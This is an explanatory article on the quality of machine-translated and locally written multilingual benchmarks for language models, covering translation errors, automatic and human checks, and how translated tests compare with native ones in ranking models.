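Some errors are already in the English source. One question in ARC, a set of American school science questions, has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) cleaned the English before translating 11,829 questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, into 28 other languages. They removed or merged duplicates, and four specialists spent about 20 hours fixing run-on words, wrong hyphens and similar faults.

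Builders then choose a translation system. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) argues that language models now translate better than Google Translate or DeepL, partly because a builder can tell them what to watch for. Even the best system may not be good enough for a smaller language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 English-to-Icelandic translation competition in which human translators scored 93.1 out of 100, the best system 84.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.9. Newer models probably do better, but many tests in use today contain translations from 2024 or earlier.

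Translators of multiple-choice questions must also decide whether to translate each question together with its options. In WinoGrande, a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but the (blank) isn't ruined. The Ukrainian verb has a neuter ending if the blank is the bed and a feminine one if it is the blanket. An existing translation used the neuter ending, so a model could choose "bed" from the grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues printed all the possible endings instead. They recommend giving the translating model the question and options in one prompt so that it can translate each in the context of the other.

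For its translated questions, Global PIQA instead had Gemini translate each text separately. When Gemini saw a question together with its options, it sometimes corrected the wrong options, which could leave a question with several right answers. Translating separately caused other faults, such as adjectives with the wrong gender, or "2026" in one place and "two thousand and twenty six" in another. Native speakers fixed most of these afterwards. A benchmark builder without native speakers is probably better off translating each question together with its options and then checking that the wrong options are still wrong.

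Some tests can be scored only if it is clear how particular words were translated. *BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) translated tests of skills such as coding and following instructions into 16 languages. In one item, a model must write an advertisement without the words "mileage" or "fuel". A program then searches the reply for the forbidden words, so it needs the exact words used in the translated instruction. In a trial with four languages, the team could recover only 68% of such keywords from Google's translations. When they put marker symbols around the keywords before translating, and tried a second kind of symbol where the first failed, they recovered 90–95%.

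### Four ways to finish the job

The first draft is cheap, and the main difference between recent projects is what happens to it afterwards.

| Project | Languages | First draft | Human correction | Automatic steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | 28 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Only where a model finds a serious error | Claude revises its own draft, then an OpenAI model checks it |
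| Huang and colleagues | 16 | Google Translate or GPT-4o | Three native speakers edit nearly every item | GPT-4o-mini picks one of the three versions |
| Yukhymenko and colleagues | 8 | GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | The model merges or ranks several drafts |
| *Global PIQA*, translated part | 131 | Gemini 2.5 Pro or 3.0 Flash | At least one native speaker corrects or approves each text | Programs look for misplaced or leftover text |

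In 15 of the languages, Xuan and colleagues paid two professional translators to rate the same sample of 280 questions, 20 from each of 14 subjects, for accuracy, fluency and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. The team's rule was to retranslate a whole subject in a language if both translators scored it below 3 on any of these criteria. This happened only with law in Yoruba. The work took more than 400 hours, and the whole project cost about $80,000, including computing.

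The 280 questions are 2.4% of the test, and 13 languages had no such check. The averages can also hide bad questions. Yoruba averaged 4.06 for accuracy, but a set in which 23% of the questions got the lowest score and the rest got the highest would average 4.08. The share of questions with a score of 1 or 2 would better show how many are unusable.

Yukhymenko and colleagues use a model instead of people to check translations. In their most thorough method, T-RANK, the model writes five drafts and ranks them in five rounds, rotating the order so that each draft appears once in every position. It then corrects the top-ranked draft. This takes 11 model calls per question, compared with six for a method that merges the drafts. The rotation is necessary because a draft's position affects how the model ranks it. Without this bias, each position would have an average rank of 3, but drafts shown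 second averaged 2.06 and those shown last averaged 3.93.

One team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare its Ukrainian translation of MMLU with the Global MMLU version. Gemini preferred the team's translation for 62% of questions and the older one for 14%, and called the rest a draw. Four mid-sized models also scored higher on the team's translations than on existing ones, with average gains ranging from 0.9 points on MMLU to 3.4 on WinoGrande. Higher scores are weak evidence of quality, though, because a translation that gives away the answer also raises scores.

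In Bulgarian, all four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points lower on the automatically translated WinoGrande than on an older version made with professional translators. On ARC and on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text, they scored 1 to 3 points higher on the automatic version. Yukhymenko and colleagues conclude that some combinations of language and test still need people. Bulgarian WinoGrande, where a single word ending can decide the answer, seems to be one of them.

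### The same 103 questions in 131 varieties

The translated part of Global PIQA had the broadest human check of these projects. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions with four options each, avoiding local dishes and customs. Gemini translated the questions, and native speakers of the target languages checked the drafts in shared spreadsheets. They had to confirm that each text had the right meaning, sounded natural, and still had the marked option as its only correct answer. Translators who rate only accuracy and fluency can miss cases where a translation changes which options are correct.

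The speakers changed 12.9% of the characters on average. Three Nigerian languages needed far more correction than the rest, with about 274 changed characters per question in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo. These three of the 131 varieties account for nearly a fifth of all the changes. They are also among the languages in which models score lowest on the finished questions, so machine drafts are least reliable in the languages where developers most need a test. The best score is 33% in Ekpeye and 37% in Idoma, and guessing would give 25%.

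The number of changed characters measures how much work a draft needed, not how much harm its errors would have done. One wrong noun can make a question unanswerable, while an awkward sentence that needs 50 changes may leave the answer the same.

Some questions couldn't be fixed. Besides the two compass questions missing from Ekpeye, the organizers dropped six from all languages, including the one about melting and dissolving sugar, because the English or the translations were ambiguous. Urhobo has words for only three colors (red, white and black), so its translator adapted the English words for blue and yellow. This kept the question usable, but a model now also has to recognize the borrowed words.

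Dropping questions in this way makes the comparison between languages fairer, but it also narrows the test. The remaining questions cover distinctions that nearly all 131 varieties can express, so they can't test whether a model can handle a language that makes different distinctions from English.

The organizers also had to check the corrections. Some speakers accidentally moved rows, deleted text or pasted it into the wrong cell. A few changed the English to match the faulty translation. The organizers caught many of these mistakes by comparing each text before and after correction. If a text had changed almost completely and now resembled a different question, someone had probably moved it.

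### Checks for builders who can't read the language

Back-translation means translating the new text back into English and comparing it with the original. It catches missing sentences and gross errors, but it misses a mistranslation of an ambiguous English word when the wrong translation turns back into the same word. In the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading comprehension test, the country Turkey appears as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Translated back into English, *kalkúnn* becomes "turkey", which differs from the original only in its missing capital letter.

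Global PIQA used English translations of its local questions for a more targeted check. It used Gemini to look for pairs of answers that meant the same thing in English, since a right and a wrong answer should differ in meaning. About 2% of the questions failed, and native speakers reviewed those again.

COMET is a family of programs trained on human ratings to score translations. They compare a translation with the source text and sometimes with a reference translation by a person. A newer version, xCOMET, also marks the errors it finds. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) uses xCOMET without references to score EU20, a set of five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score in each language was .97 to .98 for ARC, .83 to .94 for MMLU and .42 to .65 for HellaSwag.

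HellaSwag's texts are also the longest, with a median of 112 to 183 words depending on the language, and longer texts tend to get lower scores. Yukhymenko and colleagues warn that scoring programs like xCOMET work less well on longer texts, so part of HellaSwag's low score may come from xCOMET rather than from DeepL's translation. xCOMET also scored DeepL's MMLU above the human-edited Global MMLU in all five languages compared, by .01 in German and .05 in Romanian. DeepL's translations may be better, or xCOMET may favor the kind of wording that DeepL produces, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

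Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) describes errors more specifically. An annotator marks the wrong words, names the type of error, such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it as minor or major. In one Danish science question from EU20, "shorter distance" became *kortere tid*, "shorter time", which turned a question about stopping distance into one about stopping time. An annotator would mark those two words as a major mistranslation.

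Professional translators and linguists did this for 225 EU20 items, 25 in each of nine languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues then had four language models and xCOMET mark the same items. A model's mark matched a professional's if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. The team summed up the matches with this formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 of .55. It found 44% of the errors that the professionals had marked (its recall), and the F1 implies that roughly 73% of its own marks matched theirs (its precision). xCOMET's F1 was .28, and the other models scored between .13 and .23.

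These scores are hard to judge because only one professional worked on each language. A second professional might have disagreed about where an error begins or whether a clumsy phrase counts as one, and the F1 they would have reached is unknown. GPT-5.2's results also ranged from .34 to .78 across languages.

Model judges can also grade a whole text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) used Claude, Gemini and GPT models to rate Spanish translations of several tests from 1 to 5, and all three rated them very highly. Such ratings are plausible for Spanish, but they don't show that the same judges would notice errors in Wolof. A judge related to the translator may also have the same gaps. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe a test of gender bias for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Icelandic sentences and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them. The published data still includes feminine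 job titles that don't exist in Icelandic and an invented word for a nuclear power plant operator.

Careful human review is slow, even for people who know both languages. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), native speakers with translation experience rechecked a well-known set of human translations used to test translation systems. They found the work time-consuming because the English sentences were technical. But they could mark unnatural wording and the wrong level of formality, which automatic metrics often miss.

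### Three readers and the Icelandic tests

Ingimundarson and colleagues checked about a tenth of the items in each of 12 Icelandic tests, up to 250 items per test. Three of the team, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, classified each sampled item as valid, flawed (with mistakes in spelling, grammar or vocabulary), or severely flawed (with problems such as wrong answers or very poor machine translation). They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

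| Icelandic test | Translation | Items read | Alpha | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine | 250 of 9,368 | .22 | No valid items |
| MMLU | Machine | 28 of 277 | .31 | Under 10% valid |
| ARC, version used by EuroEval | Machine | 112 of 1,116 | .39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, version used by Miðeind | Machine | 112 of 1,119 | .61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| Belebele | Human, according to its makers | 90 of 900 | .49 | Fewer valid items than expected |
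| WinoGrande | Human, adapted to Iceland | 109 of 1,088 | .54 | No severely flawed items |

None of the three readers called any HellaSwag item valid, and their agreement was low only because they differed on how bad the items were. The MMLU result is much less certain. Under 10% of the 28 questions, or about two, were valid. With so small a sample, the true share could be close to a quarter, though that would still make it a very poor test.

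Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, but the one used by EuroEval, which compares models in European languages, has five times as many severely flawed items as the one from Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company. The instructions and processing around a model can evidently matter a great deal. One question in EuroEval's version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times, an error that a simple program could have found.

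In Miðeind's version, the translating model was apparently instructed to replace foreign names with Icelandic ones, so a question about the man who invented a way to reduce bacteria in milk is now about Louis Guðmundsson instead of Louis Pasteur. In Belebele, the correct answer in a list of places is *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird turkey. The Belebele paper reports that no machine translation was used, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the Icelandic translators did use it, because no fluent speaker would make that mistake.

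Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge most of the audit's weaknesses. The readers often knew which tests were machine-translated, and they were looking for flaws. The labels group harmless misspellings with serious grammatical errors, and the audit didn't measure how the flaws affect scores. EuroEval also treats its versions of MMLU and HellaSwag as unofficial and excludes them from its published ranking, which limits the harm from the two worst tests. Even so, if the readers had simply been strict, they would also have found severe flaws in the human translation of WinoGrande, and they found none.

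### How many points does an error cost?

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues measured how translation errors affect scores on EU20, which the Icelandic readers didn't do for their benchmark. They couldn't just compare scores on questions with and without translation errors, because a question may be hard for other reasons or the English may be faulty. If a model fails the German question about terrestrial plants, the fault lies with the English original, although an annotator who reads only the German would blame the translation. Even when professionals marked the errors, 8% of their marks were on words linked to a problem in the English.

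The team therefore recorded four things each time a model answered a translated question:

- whether the answer was correct,
- whether the translation had at least one error (T, which is 1 or 0),
- whether the English had at least one fault (S),
- whether the same model had answered the English version correctly (E).

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of a correct answer while the others stay the same:

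chance of a correct answer = σ(a × T + b × S + c × E + adjustments)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The adjustments account for some languages, tests and models scoring higher in general. The fitting procedure chooses the values of a, b and c that best match the recorded answers. To express the effect of T in points, the team calculated each answer's chance of being correct with T set to 1 and again with T set to 0, and averaged the differences.

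The data were 4,993 answers from eight models to 651 translated versions of questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which of the four language models had marked the errors. Among questions that the model being tested could answer in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. In the main analysis, faults in the English lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 3.5 to 3.8 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

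Leaving S out of the regression changed the estimated loss from translation errors by no more than about half a point, so the English faults don't explain the result. The team could check this only because it had marked those faults.

63% of the answers were to translations that GPT-5.2 marked as having an error. Multiplying that share by GPT-5.2's estimate of 6.76 points lost per error gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. This figure covers only the harm from errors, but English structure left over in the translations may also raise scores.

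The estimate depends on how well models find errors, and most of them did so poorly. This is less of a problem because T records only whether a translation has an error, not where it is. Random mistakes in T would usually make the effect look smaller than it is. The regression's lack of adjustment for question length is a bigger concern. A long question has more words to mistranslate, and it may also be harder to answer in a foreign language even when the translation is perfect. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues describe their result as an association rather than proof of a cause.

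The share of faulty translations is even less certain. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann and colleagues had three weaker models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Mistral Large) mark errors in EU20, and counted an item as clean if at least two of them found none. By that standard, 73% of ARC, 66% of MMLU and 57% of GSM8K was clean, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2 finding errors behind 63% of the answers. The three models also agreed poorly with the professionals in the later study, so their results are more useful for comparing tests. They rated only 19% of HellaSwag as clean, which is consistent with both the xCOMET scores and the Icelandic readers' judgments.

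The same study also found errors that can be spotted without knowing the language. For 327 of the 10,042 English questions in HellaSwag's main set, at least one translation had an empty answer option. DeepL seems to have failed on some options that are sentence fragments. In the translated HellaSwag, the worked examples placed before each question also came from the test itself, so a prompt could occasionally contain the answer. The team calculated that this leak added at most 0.08 points to a score. They repaired the empty options but did not rerun every model.

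### Do errors change which model wins?

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues used their regression to predict how the eight models would have scored without translation errors. The predicted scores were roughly 1 to 4.6 points higher, and the models' ranking barely changed. They conclude that translation errors lower all models' scores by about the same amount.

However, their formula nearly guarantees this, because it uses a single value, a, for the effect of an error on every model, and all the models answered nearly the same questions. If garbled Danish lowered one model's score much more than another's, the regression would average the two effects. A fairer test would estimate a separate effect for each model, or compare the models' real scores on a poor and a good translation.

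The results in *Recovered in Translation* allow a small comparison of the second kind. On Romanian MMLU, the four models rank in the same order on the old and new translations. On Ukrainian MMLU, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B swap first place, but they are within half a point of each other on both translations. On Romanian WinoGrande, Llama 3.1 8B moves from last place to second. Its score rises from 52.1% on the old translation to 61.6% on the new one, while Qwen3 8B rises only from 56.6% to 58.8%. Since guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande, small models have little room to differ, and a few hundred questions with revealing or misleading word endings can reorder them. Rankings on knowledge tests such as MMLU seem more reliable, at least between models that are several points apart.

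### Correct sentences that miss the point

A translation can pass a grammar check and still lose what mattered in the original. In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), seven language models translated five American marketing emails into 15 languages. They often translated the pun "will you brie mine?" as "be my cheese", which is grammatical but loses the Valentine's Day joke.

Five native speakers per language, living in the region, rated each email and 25 selected phrases from 0 to 3. Holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts, such as "koozies" (sleeves that keep drinks cold), averaged 2.19. Idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. Whole emails averaged 1.68, and GPT-5 did best with 2.10. Models left idioms in English more often than any other kind of phrase. Those cases didn't count towards the averages, so 1.65 overstates how well the models translated idioms.

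The gap between idioms and concepts is plausible because a translator can explain a koozie in a few words, while an idiom needs a local equivalent that may not exist. However, the evidence covers only four idioms and four puns, and the difficulty of individual phrases varied more than the strictness of the raters. The raters also agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .45 overall and .31 for puns, where judging whether a joke still works is partly a matter of taste.

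Test questions usually contain fewer jokes than marketing emails, so we can't use these ratings to predict how many translated MMLU questions are faulty. The ratings are more relevant to tests of everyday language and to translating local questions into English. For example, if a translator translates the *mbao* in the matatu question as "timber", the question about the bus fare is still grammatical but nobody can answer it.

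## Can a translated test stand in for one written locally?

Even a perfect translation of MMLU has no questions about local matters such as fares on matatus, the shared minibuses used in Kenya. Whether that matters depends on why someone runs the test. A company may want to choose a model to use in Denmark, while a developer may want to know how well a model does in Danish compared with other languages, or what it doesn't know about Denmark.

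A translated test can rank models correctly but misjudge how well they handle local questions. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on a translated test and 50%, 40% and 30% on a local one. The translated test puts them in the same order as the local one, but it overstates each model's local score by 30 points and doesn't show which local questions they miss.

### Two comparisons in MultiLoKo

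MultiLoKo allows a direct comparison because Hupkes and Bogoychev had the local questions translated into English and the English ones translated into the other 30 languages. They tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between local and translated questions is still useful.

Here is an invented example for one model in Bengali:

| Where the questions come from | Language of the test | Correct |
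|---|---|---|
| Bengali Wikipedia | Bengali | 30% |
| Bengali Wikipedia | English | 24% |
| English Wikipedia | Bengali | 38% |

The locality effect is the model's score on questions translated from English into Bengali minus its score on local questions in Bengali. Here it is 38 − 30 = 8, so the translated test overstates the model's score on local questions by 8 points. The mother tongue effect is the score on local questions in Bengali minus the score on the same questions in English. Here it is 30 − 24 = 6, so the model recalls local facts more easily in Bengali.

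The paper defines the sign of the locality effect inconsistently. Its text gives the formula above, but a summary table and a figure caption reverse it. The published values must be local minus translated, because they reproduce the paper's model rankings only if read that way. Reversing their sign makes them match the formula.

### How well does a model do in one language?

GPT-4o's score on the translated questions ranged from 14 points too low to 22 points too high, depending on the language, compared with its score on the local questions. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the range was 15 points too low to 21 too high. These errors are large, since both models averaged only about 34% on the local questions.

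Some of the difference is chance. The results come from 250 questions per language on each side, and at a score of 34%, two sets of that size could easily differ by 8 points even if they were equally hard overall. A gap of 22 points is too large to be chance alone, but many of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

The high and low errors nearly cancel out when averaged over all languages. For the three best models, the average locality effect was less than one point. A developer who looks only at the average could therefore conclude that translated questions are as good as local ones.

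A team that used a translated test to decide which languages to improve would often pick the wrong ones. Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages by each model's score, once on local questions and once on translated ones. The correlation between the two rankings was .54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and .64 for GPT-4o, where 1 means the same order.

Local scores aren't a perfect standard either. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all 31 languages, probably because its questions were simpler. Translating the local questions into English helps separate hard questions from weak language skills. The Bengali questions were among the hardest for the models in Bengali but among the easiest in English, so the models' Bengali was probably a bigger problem than the difficulty of the questions.

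Machine translation adds another source of error. All 11 models scored lower on average with Google's translations than with human ones, possibly because some questions became impossible to answer. Hupkes and Bogoychev report that models lost 2 to 34% of their human-translated scores. But the average losses they give, 0.4 to 5.8 points, amount to only about 10 to 25%, so the extremes are hard to reproduce. In a single language, a model could lose as much as 22 points or gain as much as 10.

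Machine translation sometimes raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on machine-translated MMLU questions in Yoruba than on human-translated ones. They suspect that much of the Yoruba text in the models' training data was also machine-translated. If so, a machine-translated test overstates how well the models handle the Yoruba that people write.

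### Claude's 24-point mother tongue effect

Most models did slightly better on local questions in the local language than in translation. This gap, called the mother tongue effect, was about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B and 3 points for GPT-4o. Of the questions these models answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, they answered fewer than half correctly in both.

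Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a mother tongue effect of 24 points, mostly because of how it formatted its answers in English rather than a loss of local knowledge. MultiLoKo requires a bare name, number or date, but in English Claude wrote out its reasoning. The scoring program couldn't find the answer in this text, so Claude scored only 4.8% even on the questions first written in English.

No other model had an effect above 6.4 points. If Claude's true effect was no larger than that, the format explains at least 18 of the 24 points. Hupkes and Bogoychev left Claude out of their analysis of how knowledge carries over between languages because of this problem.

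Format may also have lowered Claude's main ranking. If Claude had scored 40% in English, its average over the 31 languages would have risen by about one point, moving it from sixth place to fourth. Format lowered other chat models' scores too. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 19.7% as a base model, which only continues text, while its chat version scored 2.5%.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) later used MultiLoKo on newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used only the questions first written in English, because its method needed each question in several languages and the locally written ones exist in just two. Its results therefore measure how well these models use knowledge from English sources in other languages, but not their knowledge of Bengal.

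### Which model is better?

Translated questions did much better at ranking models. The 11 models in MultiLoKo ranked in the same order on local and human-translated questions. With machine translations, only three pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and their scores had already been very close.

The models were fairly easy to rank, since their average local scores ran from 2.5% to 34.4%. The top three were within half a point of each other, so they kept their order partly by luck. Format problems also made the ranking more stable, because a chat model that doesn't give short answers loses points on both kinds of question.

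*Gold vs. Translation*, by Thellmann and colleagues, is a larger comparison. It tested 29 models on about 2,800 MMLU questions translated with DeepL and compared the results with those on native tests in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. Each of the seven comparisons paired one native test with the translated test in the same language.

The model ranking on translated MMLU was closest to the ranking on Skolprov, a set of 545 questions from Swedish university entrance exams and licensing exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of .89, which means that about 94% of model pairs were in the same order. The ranking on SwedishFacts, which has 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events, was the least similar, with a tau of .51, or about 75% of pairs in the same order.

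A high tau is easier to reach here because the models ranged from 360 million to 123 billion parameters. Thellmann and colleagues sorted them into four size groups. If every model outscored all those in smaller groups on the native test, a second test that preserved this pattern but ordered the models within each group at random would still reach an average tau of about .78, because most pairs contain models from different groups.

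Someone choosing a model usually cares about the few best ones, and the tests agreed much less on those. The same five models led on Skolprov and on the Swedish translation, but only one was in the top three on both, the smallest overlap possible with a shared top five. In five of the seven pairings, the two top threes had only one model in common. The translated test is therefore useful for finding strong candidates but a poor guide for choosing between them.

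### What the translated score adds

Large models tend to do well on every test, so two rankings can agree even if the tests have little else in common. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helps predict the native score once a model's size and reading ability in the language are known. They measured reading ability with Belebele, which is available in all five languages.

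They fitted two regressions for each pairing, with the 29 models as data points:

native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score

native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated score

R squared is the share of the variation in scores between models that a regression accounts for. It is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than predicting the average score for every model.

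For Skolprov, size and reading ability gave an R squared of .856, and adding the translated score raised it to .984. The translated score therefore accounted for .128 of the remaining .144, or 89%. This percentage is easier to compare across tests than the gain itself, because size and reading ability left much more unexplained on some tests than on others.

| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Tau | R squared without translated score | Gain | Share of the remainder explained |
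|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish exams) | 14% | .89 | .856 | .128 | 89% |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 45% | .88 | .954 | .024 | 53% |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 69% | .87 | .890 | .076 | 69% |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 86% | .85 | .934 | .041 | 62% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | .82 | .951 | .009 | 18% |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 17% | .72 | .818 | .059 | 32% |
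| SwedishFacts | 98% | .51 | .353 | .035 | 5% |

The gain was statistically significant for every test except SwedishFacts. With only 29 models, a single family such as Qwen or Llama could be responsible for a result, so Thellmann and colleagues repeated each analysis 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time. The results for Skolprov, Exam-ET, NRK-Quiz and the Lithuanian test stayed significant every time. The Danish result lost significance when any one of Cohere's models, Llama or Qwen was left out, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost significance when Qwen was left out.

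Each additional point on the translated test went with only 0.14 more points on the native test SwedishFacts, compared with 1.06 on Skolprov. The plausible range for the SwedishFacts figure is −0.10 to 0.33, which includes zero but also allows for a modest link.

Size is a rough measure of a model's strength, since a new 8-billion-parameter model can beat a much older, larger one. The translated score might therefore help only because it measures general knowledge better than size does. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues added each model's score on the English version of the same MMLU questions to both regressions. The translated score still helped significantly for the same six tests, so it contains some information that the English score lacks.

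Overlap in subject matter seems to explain much of the difference between tests. Most Skolprov questions are about medicine, mathematics or physics, which MMLU also covers, and Swedish and American doctors need to know many of the same things. But MMLU has no real counterpart to questions about Danish society and institutions.

The share of culturally sensitive questions in a local test is a weaker predictor of whether a translated test can replace it. NRK-Quiz has many questions about Norwegian culture and geography, yet translated MMLU was a good substitute for it. The Estonian INCLUDE test has few sensitive questions but a lower tau, perhaps because its 224 questions are too few to rank models precisely.

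### Local facts or open questions?

Unlike the other six native tests, SwedishFacts consists almost entirely of questions about Sweden and has no answer options. Without them, a model that could recognize the right name among four may be unable to produce it, and a model that knows the name may write it in a form the scoring program rejects.

The Danish tests support the view that local content matters, because the translated MMLU score added little even though both use multiple-choice questions. However, the Danish tests had a tau of .82, well above the .51 for SwedishFacts, although both consist almost entirely of culturally sensitive questions. This suggests that local content alone doesn't fully explain the SwedishFacts result.

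MultiLoKo also suggests that a test's format affects how models rank. Its local and translated questions both require short answers, and the models ranked in the same order on both. But that ranking is averaged over many languages, so it could hide disagreements in a single language such as Swedish.

A cleaner experiment would test the same models on SwedishFacts with four answer options per question and on Skolprov without options. If SwedishFacts with options still ranked the models differently from translated MMLU, the format couldn't be the main reason for the difference.

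The results apply most directly to languages like these five, which are all spoken in northern Europe and supported by DeepL. A translated test in Ekpeye could be a much worse substitute for a locally written one, because machine-translated drafts are poor and Ekpeye speakers' schoolbooks and daily life have less in common with MMLU.

### Do local tests match what people prefer?

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared test rankings with human preferences instead of with another test. It began as a survey of 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain multilingual benchmarks. In 61% of them, the benchmark wasn't translated. *The State and Fate* found instead that most entries are translated from English, but it counts each language of a dataset as a separate entry, so a single translated test can add dozens.

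The survey excluded English-only benchmarks, but English was still the most common language among those it included. News supplied 17% of the benchmarks and social media 13%, while only 4.5% were about health and 3.8% about law.

Wu and colleagues correlated 30 models' rankings on various tests with their rankings in Chatbot Arena at the end of 2024. In Chinese, the correlation was .68 for CMMLU, which consists of Chinese exam questions, but .47 for a machine-translated MMLU and .49 for Global MMLU. They conclude that translating English benchmarks isn't enough and that local ones are crucial.

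One local test in one language is weak evidence for this. With only 30 models, a measured correlation of .68 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about .4 to .85, and a measured .47 with one from about .1 to .7. Comparing the tests on the same models may reduce this uncertainty, but the paper gives no margin of error for the difference between the two correlations.

Two translated tests also had higher correlations than CMMLU in Chinese, .82 for ARC and .86 for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Both also correlated well in the other four languages. A test's subject matter therefore seems to matter at least as much as where it was written. Voters in Chatbot Arena may prefer models that reason well, and mathematics problems measure that better than exam questions about facts.

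Wu and colleagues also credit better translation for Global MMLU's slightly higher correlations. Its advantage over the machine-translated version was at most .03 across the five languages and was largest in Russian, where most of the text in Global MMLU is still machine-translated. Differences this small can't show that human translation helps.

Chatbot Arena isn't a test of local knowledge either. Most people there want help with writing, reasoning or programming, so a model can win their votes without knowing local customs, such as those at weddings in Sichuan. CMMLU's result is therefore better evidence of how popular a chatbot will be than of what it knows about China.

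### Why Global MMLU's rankings shift

The stable rankings are compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that model rankings shift on culturally sensitive questions, because those shifts are small. The 14 models form 91 pairs, and only about four to seven pairs changed order in the average language.

That corresponds to a tau of roughly .84 to .92, close to the agreement that Thellmann and colleagues found between sensitive and agnostic questions within translated MMLU. The two teams differ in whether they emphasize the few pairs of models that swap ranks or the many that don't. A swap matters to a company choosing between those two models.

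Neither result shows whether a translated test can replace a local one, because all the questions come from MMLU. A model can score equally well on both halves and still know nothing about local topics such as Swedish elections.

### Finding what a model doesn't know locally

A translated test is least useful for finding where models do worse on local content. *Global PIQA* gives an example in Plateau Malagasy, a language of Madagascar. The best score of any model is 95% on the translated questions and 76% on the local ones. Corrected for guessing, these scores are about 93% and 52%.

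The opposite happens in Isoko, a language of southern Nigeria. Its best scores are 60% on the translated questions and 96% on the local ones, or about 47% and 92% after the correction. A developer with only the translated test would worry about Isoko and assume Malagasy was fine.

The local scores don't prove that models know more about Isoko life than about Malagasy life, because some sets of questions are easier than others. But the questions a model misses are more useful than its score for finding gaps in its knowledge. If a model gets most questions about Malagasy funerals wrong, a developer knows what to work on, even if nobody can tell whether the Malagasy questions are harder than the Isoko ones.

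## What changes when the questions are about pictures?

Translating an English question about a photo into Swahili doesn't change the photo. If the photo shows a yellow school bus outside an American high school, the Swahili question is still about American life. Likewise, a question about a photo of a matatu tests knowledge of Kenya even when asked in English.

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers mostly test them with visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Romero and colleagues write that the images in common question sets mostly show Western scenes, and that translated sets usually keep those images. Two earlier projects had begun to change this. For MaRVL, released in 2021, native speakers of five languages, including Swahili and Tamil, chose what to show and which photos to use. Crossmodal-3600, released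 in 2022, has 3,600 photos from regions where people speak its 36 languages, with captions in each language.

Photos from many countries don't necessarily test local knowledge. A model can label a photo "lavash" without knowing how Armenians bake or serve it. Dollar Street contains photos of household objects from homes around the world, and GLDv2 contains photos of landmarks. *Tanawpamana* (2026), which introduces a test on Philippine heritage sites, cites the CulturalVQA paper's argument that such collections mainly measure recognition.

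### CVQA: 5,239 images from 30 countries

CVQA has 10,374 multiple-choice questions, about two per image. Romero and colleagues grouped them into 39 country-language pairs, such as Mexico–Spanish and Indonesia–Javanese, with at least 200 questions each. Mexico and Spain therefore have separate questions although they share a language, and Indonesia has separate questions for Javanese and Indonesian.

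The annotators were fluent in the language and familiar with the local culture. Of the 36 annotators (out of 76) whose details the team had, about 89% had lived in the country for more than 16 years. Annotators who contributed at least 100 validated questions earned co-authorship.

Annotators chose images in ten categories, such as food, vehicles and pop culture. They wrote up to three questions per image, in the local language and in English, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. A second annotator for the same country and language then checked the work. The most common problems were language mistakes, questions with no cultural content, questions that people could answer without the image, and images from sources that weren't allowed.

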